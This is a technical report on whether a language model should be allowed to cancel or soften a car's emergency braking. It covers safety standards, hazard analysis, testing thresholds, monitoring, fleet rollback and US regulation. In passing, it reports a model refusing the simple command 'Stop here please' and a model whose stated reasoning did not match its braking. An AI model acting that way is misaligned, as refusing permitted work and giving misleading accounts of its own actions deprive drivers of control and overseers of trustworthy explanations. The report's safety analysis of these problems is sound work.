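When control returns to the VLA after braking, a separate rule makes the car hold its speed for a tenth of a second and then request a new plan. The old plan was based on the car continuing to move, so its next positions lay far ahead of where the car was after braking. Following it would have made the car accelerate hard towards the obstacle.

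Across two runs of the same 150 scenes, the brake cut the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11. The number in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 in both runs to 25 in one and 23 in the other.

The scene-by-scene results suggest that these rear-end collisions do not justify letting a model cancel unnecessary braking. Without the brake, 11 of the 25 scenes in the first run also had a rear-end collision, 11 ended with the car causing a collision, one ended with the car leaving its permitted corridor, and two had no problems. In 12 of the 14 new cases, the brake had therefore prevented a worse outcome, and cancelling it might have brought that outcome back. Some of these scenes may also have had a rear-end collision only because the brake prevented a crash that would have ended them earlier.

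The brake eliminated at-fault collisions in 26 of the 35 scenes that had them in the first run. Among the 65 scenes that had earned full marks without the brake, three gained an at-fault collision and two gained a rear-end collision. If a model could cancel the brake and wrongly did so in a quarter of real emergencies, it would bring back six or seven at-fault collisions while preventing at most five others. This rough estimate shows how accurate a model must be before letting it cancel the brake helps.

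The brake's settings involved a similar tradeoff. An early version, tested on recordings of earlier runs, braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but it also braked in 29 of 46 incident-free drives, mostly for cars parked at the kerb. After the researchers narrowed the monitored area and made other changes, the final version caught 29 of the 41 collisions and braked in 19 of 62 incident-free drives. Six of the 12 at-fault collisions that remained in the first simulated run involved obstacles about 2 metres to the side, which entered the narrower area too late or not at all.

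A language model might help here without any control over the existing brake. The narrow brake could always act alone, so it would still work as before if the model was late or wrong. The wider brake would act only if the model also called for braking. With the error rates from the opening example, the car would catch about 36 of the 41 collisions and brake in about a third of the incident-free drives. Nobody has tested this combination, and the estimate assumes that the model's errors are independent of the detector's.

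Tuning the settings on the test scenes may have made the brake look better than it is. The competition score also favours the brake, because being hit from behind only stops the car from gaining further progress, while an at-fault collision reduces the score to zero. Even so, the average score rose only from 0.517 to 0.599, with 41 scenes improving and 28 getting worse.

### What happens when the safety layer is weaker

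Qi and Guan (2026) ran a more extreme test in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, simulating 22 cars on a 230-metre circular road. A language model in each car adjusted its speed every half second. Qi and Guan instructed the models in the prompt never to hit the car in front, and a conventional safety layer could override the models when the gap became too small.

The simulator recorded no collisions in five minutes with the full safety layer, 84 with a softer version and 7,848 with a minimal one. The last number must include repeated counts of the same contact, since 22 cars can't have thousands of separate crashes in that time. Each version had only one run, and the cars started 6 metres apart at 30 km/h. But the prompt was the same each time, so telling a model to avoid collisions is no substitute for a layer that can enforce that instruction.

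The safety layer also slowed traffic. Small differences between the models' speed choices gradually closed some gaps between cars, which made the layer brake, and the braking spread backwards as stop-and-go waves. Average speed fell to 5.4 m/s, compared with 7.8 m/s when conventional software drove every car. Removing most of the layer made speeds vary even more, so the better remedy is a model that the layer needs to override less often.

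If the model's action breaks a safety rule, *GuardAD* handles the disagreement by describing the problem to the model in words and requesting another answer. In the 20-trial test described earlier, collisions fell from 13 to eight. The researchers appear to have counted any stop command in the last 2.5 seconds as preventing the collision, even if it came too late for the car to stop.

The same study also compared asking the model again with forcing a stop or slowdown, using a separate set of accident videos. Another language model judged whether each answer would lead to an accident. Asking again cut the accident rate from 64% to 36%, while forcing a stop or slowdown cut it to 29%. However, forcing a stop or slowdown lowered the score for general driving performance from 42 to 38, while asking again raised it to 52. Asking again therefore seems better for ordinary decisions, when there is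 time. With the system added, the average answer took 1.8 seconds, which is too slow for most emergency stops.

### A brake with its own sensor

The Simplex architecture is a long-established way to pair a capable controller with a simpler, more conservative one. The capable controller normally drives, and a monitor switches to the conservative one when something looks unsafe. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) applies this architecture to a vision-language-action model (VLA), but its monitor mainly checks whether the planned direction matches the navigation instruction. The monitor would not detect a pedestrian standing on the correct route, so the car would still need an emergency brake.

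*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that comes much closer to full independence. It has its own small computer, its own laser scanner mounted low at the front of the car, and direct control of the brakes. It receives only the planned path from the main driving system. It scans the area the car's body will sweep through on that path, including the extra width the car needs in a tight turn.

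The monitor uses its own version of the "either" rule. It can brake if a nearby object is blocking the path, even before it has measured the object's speed, or if the object's motion leaves too little time to stop. If neither sign is conclusive, it combines the two into a single risk score. Most of these checks must hold for two or three scans in a row, to filter out brief errors.

Pan and colleagues tested the braking rule in 400,000 simulated encounters at 3 to 30 km/h. The monitor failed to respond to 0.05% of avoidable collisions when a vehicle ahead braked, but to 24.2% when a small target such as a pedestrian crossed the path. It also braked in 1.12% of harmless crossings.

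Even those figures overstate the monitor's performance, because they count brake commands rather than collisions avoided. In crossings, the average command came 0.35 seconds before the expected impact, which is how long the simulated brakes needed to reach full force. The researchers accept this because they expect the main system to handle most crossings and want few needless stops. A language model that recognises someone about to cross could slow the car earlier. The monitor's remaining weakness is that it watches the wrong area if the car doesn't follow the planned path.

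### How carmakers divide authority

Companies that put VLAs in production cars also keep a conventional layer. Nvidia says its DRIVE AV software runs an end-to-end AI driving system in parallel with a safety system built with classical methods. At the CES trade show in January 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang said that a separate evaluator judges whether the situation suits Alpamayo, the company's VLA, or the car should fall back on the simpler system. The evaluator therefore determines which system controls the car, so its mistakes matter as much as the VLA's.

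Li Auto also uses a VLA for driving, but its learned emergency brake is a separate network without a language model. Waymo likewise uses a separate onboard layer to check every trajectory.

The evidence for XPeng is weaker. *小鹏VLA自适应减速，遇到突发情况靠谱吗？*, an article on Sina Finance by 座舱笔记 (2026), describes a function in which a VLA adjusts how strongly the car slows after the driver lifts off the accelerator. The function responds to conditions such as red lights, bends and slowing traffic, and the driver remains in charge. The article presents it as an aid to everyday driving, not a replacement for a person's response to an emergency. According to a notice at the end, however, AI generated the text from public information, so the article is no substitute for XPeng's own documentation.

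These accounts show that the companies do not rely on a VLA alone, but not how often the VLA and the safety layer disagree or which turns out to be right. Fleet records of those disagreements would be better evidence for choosing a rule than any of the simulations here.

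## What must be shown before a model may overrule a safety function?

A model that can cancel emergency braking needs at least as much proof as the brake itself, because one wrong cancellation undoes a correct decision to brake. To show that it wrongly cancels fewer than one in 10,000 justified stops, its developers would need about 30,000 emergencies without a wrongful cancellation. No published test of a language-model brake comes close to that number.

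### What the safety standards cover

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers faults, such as a memory error that sends the brake a cancel command the model never issued. Engineers rate the resulting hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a person could still prevent the harm. The rating gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the strictest design and testing. Software with no safety role needs only ordinary quality management.

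A driverless car has nobody to press the brake pedal, so losing the emergency brake gets the worst rating for controllability. The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) then depends largely on how common the situation is. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW argued for the safety of a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. In one example, hitting a vehicle that partly blocks the lane is rated ASIL B, but the same hazard would be rated C or D in a more common situation.

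ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers it. For example, if a model mistakes a child for a picture on the side of a van, the car doesn't brake even though no part has failed. Werling and colleagues add that engineers following ISO 26262 are expected to fix every error they find, which is impossible for perception. They can improve a pedestrian detector but can never guarantee that it will work in every new combination of conditions.

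ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It covers machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods. Werling and colleagues object that it assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into an error limit for the AI component. Setting that limit is a large part of the safety work for a cancel command.

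UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It sets no pass mark. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) cites a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, so it is possible to make one for a neural network.

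In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, the VLA that often crashed when Huang and colleagues gave it a deadline. Yu and colleagues analysed five functions, including processing camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, but none concerns response time. A carefully structured safety case can therefore still omit a hazard that causes crashes.

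### Why the power to cancel carries the brake's integrity level

ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, compares combined software to a chain that is only as trustworthy as its weakest link unless further measures are taken. If the brake meets ASIL B and a model with no integrity level can release it, the car's emergency braking no longer meets ASIL B. The model must therefore meet the same level as the brake.

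A model that only advises can avoid this requirement if engineers show that it cannot interfere with the brake. ZVEI lists memory, timing and communication as the three routes for interference. For example, a model on the same computer might overwrite the brake's data or take up processor time the brake needs. If engineers close these routes, the brake will still work when the model gives bad advice.

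Letting the model add braking is an intermediate case. It cannot cause a missed activation, but Werling and colleagues treat unnecessary braking above a comfort level as a hazard that can have its own integrity level. Limiting the model to gentle braking would make that hazard less severe.

ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement between redundant parts, so that two ASIL B parts can together meet an ASIL D requirement. The model and the brake could share the requirement this way only if they were sufficiently independent and each could meet the original requirement alone. Otherwise, both would keep the original level, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains for parts that lack independence.

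Two brakes that can each stop the car could meet these conditions, but a brake and a model that can cancel it cannot, because the brake no longer meets the requirement on its own if the model can release it. Pairing the brake with the model provides redundancy only against false activations.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a hard-to-verify AI component with a simpler monitor that detects its failures and puts the system into a safe state. For a cancel command, the monitor would have to recognise when cancelling is wrong. If a simple program could do that reliably, the car would have little need for the model.

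A partial check is more realistic. The monitor could block any cancellation while a laser scanner detects a solid object in the car's path, which would still let the model cancel braking for a shadow or a flat steel plate. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) similarly makes the safety of the whole vehicle depend on a small trusted core of monitor, sensors and actuators. But the scanner will sometimes miss an object too, which is why Werling and colleagues conclude that even redundant sensor channels must keep the original integrity level under the current standard.

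### A hazard analysis of the cancel command

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in the commands that one part of a system gives another. A command can be dangerous because it is wrong, missing, or badly timed, or because it lasts too long or ends too soon. The table applies these categories to the cancel command. The examples and requirements are a synthesis and do not come from a standard.

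| Unsafe command | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The model takes a child for a picture and releases the brake | No cancellation while an independent sensor measures an obstacle in the path |
| Late | The car brakes for a shadow, and a pedestrian steps out before the model's answer arrives | Each cancellation applies to one detected object and expires after a fixed time |
| Missing | The model gives no answer while the car brakes for a shadow | Without a valid answer, the brake stays on |
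| Too long | A cancellation for a shadow still blocks the brake when a pedestrian appears | Any new obstacle ends the cancellation at once |

There is little time to correct a wrong override. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking at 8 m/s² for a child 15 metres ahead. It would stop with almost 3 metres to spare. Half a second later, when the car is doing 36 km/h and is 9 metres from the child, the model wrongly releases the brake. The car can still stop in time only if the brake comes back on within 0.3 seconds. If the brake stays off for half a second, the car hits the child at about 20 km/h. If it stays off for a full second, the car has already hit the child at 36 km/h. Real brakes need time to build up force, so the true limit is below 0.3 seconds.

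A missing command is the least dangerous of the four if the model has to cancel braking explicitly, because the car then behaves as it would without the model. If the brake instead waits for the model's approval, a missing answer becomes a missed activation. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can fail to give a command even when the request is very simple. The study tested an open-source voice-control system with 30 spoken driving commands and four language models. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request.

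The expiry time matters because a command can arrive late. In the same test, the slowest response from Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 105 seconds from speech to command. These trials were meant to reveal possible failures, not to measure how common they are. Feakins and colleagues also drew up a safety argument for language models in vehicle control, but marked parts of it as incomplete because existing methods could not support them.

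### Tracing a wrong command back to training

Ordinary STPA usually examines a system in operation, so it might show only that the model gave the wrong command. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to the model's development and internal layers. The paper applies this method, called DeepSTPA, to an emergency brake that learns by trial and error, which makes the study the closest precedent for analysing a language-model brake.

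An analysis with plain STPA can show that the learned brake fails to give the correct signal. DeepSTPA also treats the developers' decisions as commands that can be unsafe, such as choosing poor training settings or leaving a secondary goal out of the reward function, so that the network never learns to pursue it. Inside the network, a layer might extract too little information from its input, or the network might estimate the value of an action incorrectly. To address incorrect value estimates, Qi and colleagues derive requirements such as more varied training data and a better-designed reward.

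The same method clearly applies to design choices in Dual-AEB that a diagram of the finished car would not show, such as its equal penalties for false and missed activations and its deliberately wrong braking advice.

The evidence for DeepSTPA is limited. Its developers judged that it gave more comprehensive results than plain STPA but took more time and was more complex. They did not measure whether it prevented any failures. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose language model would also struggle to use DeepSTPA because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, the buyer has no control over the training data or training decisions.

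### Deciding whether a brake was justified

In the MathWorks simulation, the car stops 2.1 metres short of the child. A recording would show a car that braked hard and hit nothing, as would a recording of a false activation. Engineers need a way to distinguish necessary braking from false activations before they can count wrongful cancellations.

In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) judged whether emergency braking was justified by simulating what would have happened without it. They used drone recordings of real traffic and calculated when a simple emergency braking system would have intervened. For each intervention, they simulated a car that followed the real car's path but kept its acceleration constant, as if the driver had not noticed the danger, while the other road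 users moved as they had in the recording. If the simulated car hit the object that had triggered the brake, they classified the intervention as justified.

Removing incomplete and faulty recordings left 204 interventions, of which the rule classed 36 as justified and 168 as false. Three people with a background in automotive engineering also judged each intervention. All three gave the same overall answer in 73% of cases, and on average they agreed with the rule more than with one another.

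The rule can be too lenient or too strict in judging whether an intervention was justified. In 18 of the 36 justified cases, a change in acceleration of well under 1 m/s² would have prevented the collision, so an emergency stop was hardly necessary. The rule also classes an intervention as false if the car would have missed a cyclist by a few centimetres without it. Betschinske and Peters recommend using the rule to support human reviewers for now, not to replace them.

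They deliberately class doubtful cases as false to avoid undercounting false activations. A test of cancellations needs the opposite default, because otherwise a model that cancels a doubtful stop gets credit for a correct decision. The test should count such a cancellation as wrongful unless the reconstruction shows that the car would have passed with a clear margin.

The reconstruction is somewhat easier for an autonomous vehicle, because engineers can use the driving software's recorded plan instead of guessing what a driver would have done. They would still have to estimate whether the software's next plan would have slowed the car anyway.

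### How many emergencies are enough?

Suppose a model wrongly cancels a share *p* of justified stops. If the stops are independent, the chance that it makes no such mistake in *n* of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*).

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 emergencies without a wrongful cancellation, the true rate could still plausibly be 1%. Bringing the bound down to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 emergencies. Each mistake along the way raises the number needed:

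| Wrongful cancellations | Emergencies needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |

If a car meets one emergency every 100 hours, as in the earlier illustration, meeting 30,000 emergencies takes 3 million hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need 300 days. The trials have to cover the variety of real emergencies, so replaying one recorded emergency 30,000 times would not help.

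Is one in 10,000 the right target? A conventional brake that already misses 10% of emergencies would hardly get worse by missing another 0.01%, so a looser target might be defensible. One in 1,000 would take only 3,000 emergencies. But risk budgets for automated driving can be much stricter. In Werling and colleagues' example, the partly blocked lane occurs once every 50 hours, failing to react always causes a collision, and one collision in ten causes an injury of the relevant severity. If they allow one such injury per billion hours, the permitted failure rate is

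10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one failure in 2 million encounters. Their numbers are illustrative, but by that measure one in 10,000 is lenient.

Werling and colleagues reduce the testing needed by combining independent parts. In one example, the car brakes when at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. The three sensors miss zero, one and two of 1,000 pedestrians, respectively, which gives an estimated failure rate of about 1 in 90,000 for the combination. Testing the combination as a whole would take about 100 times as many trials.

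The same approach could help with cancellations. Suppose the brake releases only if both the model and a separate sensor check find no danger. If each is wrong in at most 1% of emergencies and their errors are independent, both are wrong in at most one in 10,000, and 300 error-free trials of each could support that claim. But independence is hard to prove. Werling and colleagues note that radar and laser scanners can both fail to separate a stationary object from its background. If such a shared weakness makes both checks miss the danger in one emergency in 1,000, the combined error rate is at least that high, even if each check meets its 1% limit.

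### What simulation and shadow mode can supply

Simulation can produce emergencies too rare or dangerous to stage. It can also pair a real emergency with a false one, such as a pedestrian and a poster of a pedestrian in the same place, so that a model cannot pass by always braking or always cancelling the braking.

Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025) used a small set of opposing tests like this in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*. They had language models write code for an evasive lane change, then ran it in five scenarios where the car had to change lane and two where it must not. With GPT-4, the 26th version was the first to pass all seven tests. Although the language model does not drive here and engineers can inspect the finished code, Nouri and colleagues use simulation only as a preliminary check before that review. Seven scenarios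 can expose a mistake, but they are too few to estimate how often it would occur on the road.

In shadow mode, the model would log the cancellations it would have made, without carrying them out. Li Auto's learned brake also only logged its decisions at first. Shadow mode tests the model on real images, at real speeds and on the car's own chip, without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

Shadow mode cannot show what would happen after the model cancelled braking. The conventional system still slows the car, so later images show a safer scene than the model would have faced if its cancellation had taken effect. Engineers can therefore judge the first decision to cancel, but not whether the model would have corrected a wrong one in time. They would need simulation or a closed track to test that.

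### Granting authority in stages

The following sequence is a synthesis of this evidence, with illustrative numbers. The model could give advice at any stage after the first, as long as it cannot interfere with the brake.

| Stage | What the model may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and simulation | Answer recorded and simulated scenes | No wrongful cancellation in 3,000 varied emergencies; the brake stays on after every late, missing or invalid answer |
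| Shadow mode | Log its decisions in real cars | The longest delay on the car's own chip stays within the limit; needless braking would be rarer than the conventional brake's false activations |
| Gentle braking | Add up to 3 m/s² of braking, but only log cancellations | No wrongful cancellation in 30,000 emergencies; no increase in rear-end collisions or near misses |
| Softened braking | Reduce a hard stop to 3 m/s² if an independent sensor finds no obstacle | No wrongful reduction in another 30,000 emergencies; fewer near misses from behind |
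| Cancellation | Release the brake, subject to the same sensor check | None: monitoring continues, and one wrongful cancellation returns the model to shadow mode |

A model that never cancelled emergency braking would meet most of these safety conditions. Before a model is allowed to soften braking, it should therefore also have to identify a useful share of false activations early enough to protect the driver behind.

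A model should be allowed to soften braking before it is allowed to cancel it, because mistaken softening does less harm. In the example with the child 15 metres ahead, reducing the braking to 3 m/s² after half a second leads to an impact at 24 km/h, compared with 36 km/h if the brake releases completely. But the child is still hit, so the model must meet the brake's integrity level for softening braking as well as for cancelling it.

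### Why a new model, prompt or chip reopens the case

A record of 30,000 emergencies is evidence about the version of the system that produced it, and may not apply after the system changes. A newer model can perform worse, as Alpamayo 2 did at reacting to pedestrians in Theodoridis and colleagues' tests. Rewording the prompt can change how likely the model is to report danger, and running it on a different chip can change how long it takes to answer, as happened with Dual-AEB.

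ISO 26262 lets developers tailor the safety work to what changed, so they don't always have to repeat all of it for a new version. Werling and colleagues record the sensor data from their track tests and run each new version of their software on it. A carmaker could do the same with recorded emergencies and review every decision that changed. It should withhold some recordings from the developers, because a team that tunes each version on the same emergencies will eventually fit the model to those particular cases.

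Even if a new version performs perfectly on old recordings, it still needs a period in shadow mode, though a shorter one, because it may fail in situations the recordings do not contain. The carmaker also needs control over when the model changes. If a supplier can update a cloud model without notice, the car may be running a version that nobody has tested with its brake.

Traffic also changes, even if the software does not, so BMW's framework includes monitoring after release. In one example, a team reviews every minimal-risk manoeuvre across the fleet around the clock and can shut the system down on stretches of road where incidents cluster. A model that can cancel braking would need the same review of every cancellation, and a way to withdraw that power across the fleet without disabling the conventional brake.

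## Who supervises the model on the road, and what does the law require?

People can supervise a braking model only by setting its limits in advance and reviewing its decisions afterwards, because an emergency is over before anyone can approve or veto the braking. None of the main vehicle-safety rules in the United States, Europe or China bans a language model from the braking system. Under these rules, the company behind the car is expected to answer for what the model does.

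### A person needs about a second

Some tests in the US emergency braking standard require the driver to brake. Under the eCFR text, testers press the pedal 1.0 second after the collision warning, which is a reasonable benchmark for an alert person's reaction time.

A supervisor who takes one second to react would be too late if a pedestrian stepped out 1.5 seconds ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. Braking would start with half a second left, but it would have to start with 0.87 seconds left to avoid a collision, so the car would hit the pedestrian at about 33 km/h. A remote supervisor would take even longer, because the images have to reach the control room and the command has to travel back.

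A person would respond too slowly even if the car braked immediately and needed approval only to cancel the braking. At 8 m/s², the car slows from 50 to 21 km/h in the first second, so the driver behind would have to react before the person could approve even a correct cancellation. A person also could not undo a wrong cancellation in time. In the earlier example of a child 15 metres ahead, the car had to resume braking within 0.3 seconds.

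Much shorter delays can also cause a remote supervisor to miss danger. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car that sends a remote operator questions, such as whether it can turn before a pedestrian reaches the crossing. The system marks on an overhead view where a collision is likely by the time the operator's answer takes effect. The baseline operator judged the scene as if the answer took effect immediately.

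In both cases, the operator was a program that refused the manoeuvre and made the car brake if it estimated the probability of a collision at above 30%. The table shows the share of 100 trials that ended in a collision, first for the baseline and then with the delay taken into account.

| Delay | Merging | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 100% → 16% | 81% → 9% | 49% → 12% |
| 0.3 s | 100% → 37% | 83% → 34% | 46% → 16% |
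| 0.4 s | 100% → 66% | 97% → 73% | 54% → 37% |

(The published table appears to swap the first two left-turn baselines. The order here matches the study's text and its reduction ratios.)

In the right turn, when the delay was 0.3 seconds or more, the operator saw the risk begin to rise but did not see it pass 30% before the impact. In the left turn, this happened with delays longer than 0.2 seconds.

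The trials used a simple motion predictor instead of real people, who might anticipate a turn better. No trial was run without a delay, so it is unclear how many of the baseline collisions the delay caused. But even when the delay was taken into account, 37% to 73% of trials with a 0.4-second delay ended in a collision, and a person needs more than twice that long to press a pedal.

Remote help is much better suited to a car that has stopped and can wait, but someone must decide beforehand that the car will wait. Cruise's car in San Francisco moved again less than a tenth of a second after stopping, too soon for a remote assistant to object.

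### What to log for each override

Later review depends on what the car recorded. The list below is a synthesis, not a legal standard.

| What to record | What it lets reviewers do |
|---|---|
| Sensor state: images, radar and laser measurements, and any fault or blockage, from several seconds before to several seconds after | Replay the scene and check what the car could have detected |
| Speed, TTC and required deceleration when the conventional brake triggered | Work out how much time was left |
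| Both verdicts, with the time each arrived | Separate a wrong answer from a late one |
| Versions of the model, prompt and brake software, and the chip | Match the decision to the version that engineers tested |
| Outcome: the braking applied, the smallest gap, any contact, and the distance to the vehicle behind | Judge whether the override helped or did harm |

The car should keep this record whenever the model and the conventional brake disagree, even when the model's decision is not carried out. A log of overrides alone would omit the false activations that the model failed to cancel.

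NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, which introduced the US standard in 2024, describes a proposal to record any emergency braking that cut the car's speed by more than 20 km/h. Bosch objected that a data recorder cannot determine whether the decision to brake was reasonable given the sensor data. Volkswagen said that judging an activation would usually require camera images, which most current vehicles lack the processing and storage to keep. NHTSA dropped the proposal for this standard.

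Both objections are good reasons to store images. Ten seconds of video from six cameras, at 10 megabits per second each, takes up 75 megabytes, which should be manageable for a robotaxi that saves only disagreements. The 20 km/h trigger could also have missed cancellations. If a model releases the brake after half a second at 8 m/s², the car has slowed by only about 14 km/h, too little for the recorder to save the event.

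### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

A model's written reasoning may help investigators less than it seems to, because the model's text and its braking can disagree, as Theodoridis and colleagues found. A sentence such as "the figure is part of an advertisement" may be true without being the reason the model released the brake.

Investigators can test a model's explanation by changing the scene. If the explanation is that the model cancelled the brake because of an advertisement, they can remove the advertisement from the recorded images and put a real pedestrian in its place. If the model still cancels, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. They should run each version several times if the model's outputs vary. The explanation is still worth keeping because investigators can use it to decide what to test first.

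### Alarms, automatic withdrawal and rollback

A car should immediately and automatically lose the power to cancel braking under certain conditions, such as a blocked sensor, an answer from the model that misses its deadline, or a model version that does not match the approved one. The conventional brake keeps working throughout.

Other problems are visible only across a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars normally log a total of 20 cancellations a day. An alarm set at 35 would go off by chance less than once a year. If a faulty update doubled the rate to 40, the alarm would go off on the first day about four times in five. A sudden fall in cancellations should also trigger an alarm, because the model may have stopped responding.

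An alarm based on the number of cancellations can go off before anyone has judged them. Reviewers then have to replay each scene with the brake left on to determine whether any cancellation was wrongful. As in the staged plan described earlier, one confirmed wrongful cancellation should return the model to shadow mode throughout the fleet.

The operator also needs a way to reach every car. One option is to make the permission to cancel expire daily unless the operator renews it, so that a car without a network connection loses it automatically. The operator should switch off the permission before restoring an older model, because installing software takes longer and the older version may have faults of its own.

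A gradual release limits the harm in the meantime. The fleet of 1,000 cars in the earlier testing example would meet 100 emergencies a day. If an update wrongly cancelled 1% of justified stops, that fleet would have about one wrongful cancellation a day, while a trial group of 50 cars would have about one every 20 days. However, the fault would also take longer to detect in the smaller group.

An incident review should also search the rest of the fleet's logs for the same mistake, since other cars may have released the brake and avoided a crash only by luck. People who did not develop the model should decide whether to restore its control of the brakes, because its developers have an interest in a favourable decision.

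### The US emergency braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 requires emergency braking to work for vehicles ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h. The track tests cover narrower speed ranges but allow no contact. A car must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 80 km/h if the driver doesn't brake, and up to 100 km/h if the driver does. The pedestrian tests have top speeds of 50 to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario, and some take place in the dark.

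One test closely resembles the MathWorks example. A child dummy walks out at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars, whose sides can be as little as 2.2 metres from the middle of the approaching car's path. The child covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. At 50 km/h, the highest speed for this test, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² must start braking at a TTC of 0.87 seconds to stop in time, which leaves about 0.7 seconds for the decision. A car that waited 1.21 seconds for Dual-AEB's output would hit the dummy at nearly 40 km/h.

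Both false-activation tests are run at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. NHTSA acknowledges that these tests are far from comprehensive and adds that excessive false activations may count as a safety defect even if a car passes both.

The standard also bars manufacturers from fitting a switch that turns emergency braking off. It makes exceptions for police vehicles, towing, low-range four-wheel drive, and cases where another system interferes with emergency braking. Carmakers had argued that drivers needed a switch because of false activations. NHTSA replied that turning emergency braking off would not solve an engineering problem. If the system deactivates itself, even partly, the vehicle must show the driver a warning light.

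A model that cancels the brake could comply with the standard, which does not prescribe how a system decides. A manufacturer could treat the model as part of the emergency brake and certify the two together, but the car would have to pass every test with the model running. Cancelling a false activation would then be acceptable. The manufacturer could hardly use the exception for interfering systems to excuse a wrong cancellation, because the model's purpose is to influence the brake.

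But the tests could easily miss rare mistakes. A model that wrongly cancels one justified stop in 100 has a 60% chance of completing 50 test runs without an error. Even if the car passed, NHTSA could order the manufacturer to recall it for a dangerous defect.

US law also forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair businesses from knowingly making a required safety device inoperative. An over-the-air update to cars already on the road might violate that rule if it let the model defeat a certified emergency brake.

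Swerving instead of stopping looks harder to reconcile with the standard. The robotaxi company Zoox asked NHTSA to exempt automated vehicles, arguing partly that they have other ways to avoid a collision. NHTSA declined, saying it expected such vehicles to be able to identify an imminent crash and brake for it, but it left open the possibility of separate crash-avoidance rules for them later. As written, the standard requires the car to apply its brakes, so SACA's lane changes without braking would not satisfy it in the tested situations.

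### The dispute over the 2029 deadline

Carmakers do not have to meet these requirements until September 2029. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published on 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. Despite the title, the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a new rule, and the public has 60 days to comment on the proposal.

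The agency's reason is that the technology has improved less than it expected. In early tests, 2025 vehicle models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. When carmakers sued to overturn the rule in January 2025, they called it "practically impossible with available technology", Carrier Management reported.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group says that carmakers already had more than five years to prepare and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. It also finds the decision hard to reconcile with the government's push to deploy autonomous vehicles faster, since those vehicles rely on automatic braking. The National Consumers League (2026) also opposes the delay.

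The 90% figure is not a strong argument, because "some form" includes systems that meet only the undemanding voluntary commitment. AAA's tests support NHTSA's view of the technology, since even the 2024 models sometimes hit a stationary car at 72 km/h and the standard requires them to avoid one at 80 km/h. But the tests do not show that carmakers need until 2031, because the same models had improved so much since 2017. NHTSA itself estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year, so an unnecessary delay would lead to avoidable deaths.

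Until the standard takes effect, a US carmaker experimenting with a language model that controls the brakes must comply with the general law on defects but does not have to pass a specific automatic emergency braking (AEB) test.

### Driverless cars and crash reports in the US

Federal brake rules still require cars to have a brake pedal. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announced a proposal in June 2026 to drop that requirement for vehicles that people will never drive. These vehicles would still have to meet the existing stopping distances.

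Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that testers would measure stopping distance from the moment the driving system transmits its electronic braking command, so the time the system takes to decide would not count. A car that spent 1.21 seconds deciding at 50 km/h would travel almost 17 metres before the measurement began. The test would check the brakes, not the model, and NHTSA says it is developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles perform in real driving.

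The proposal would also require on-board systems to control the braking, so a cloud model could not be the sole controller. A cloud model could presumably still send recommendations to the on-board system.

On the same day, NHTSA withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have reported more about their automated vehicles in exchange for possible exemptions from the rules. The agency expected few companies to join. Independent assessors would have been an essential part of the programme, so withdrawing it leaves more of the supervision to the companies.

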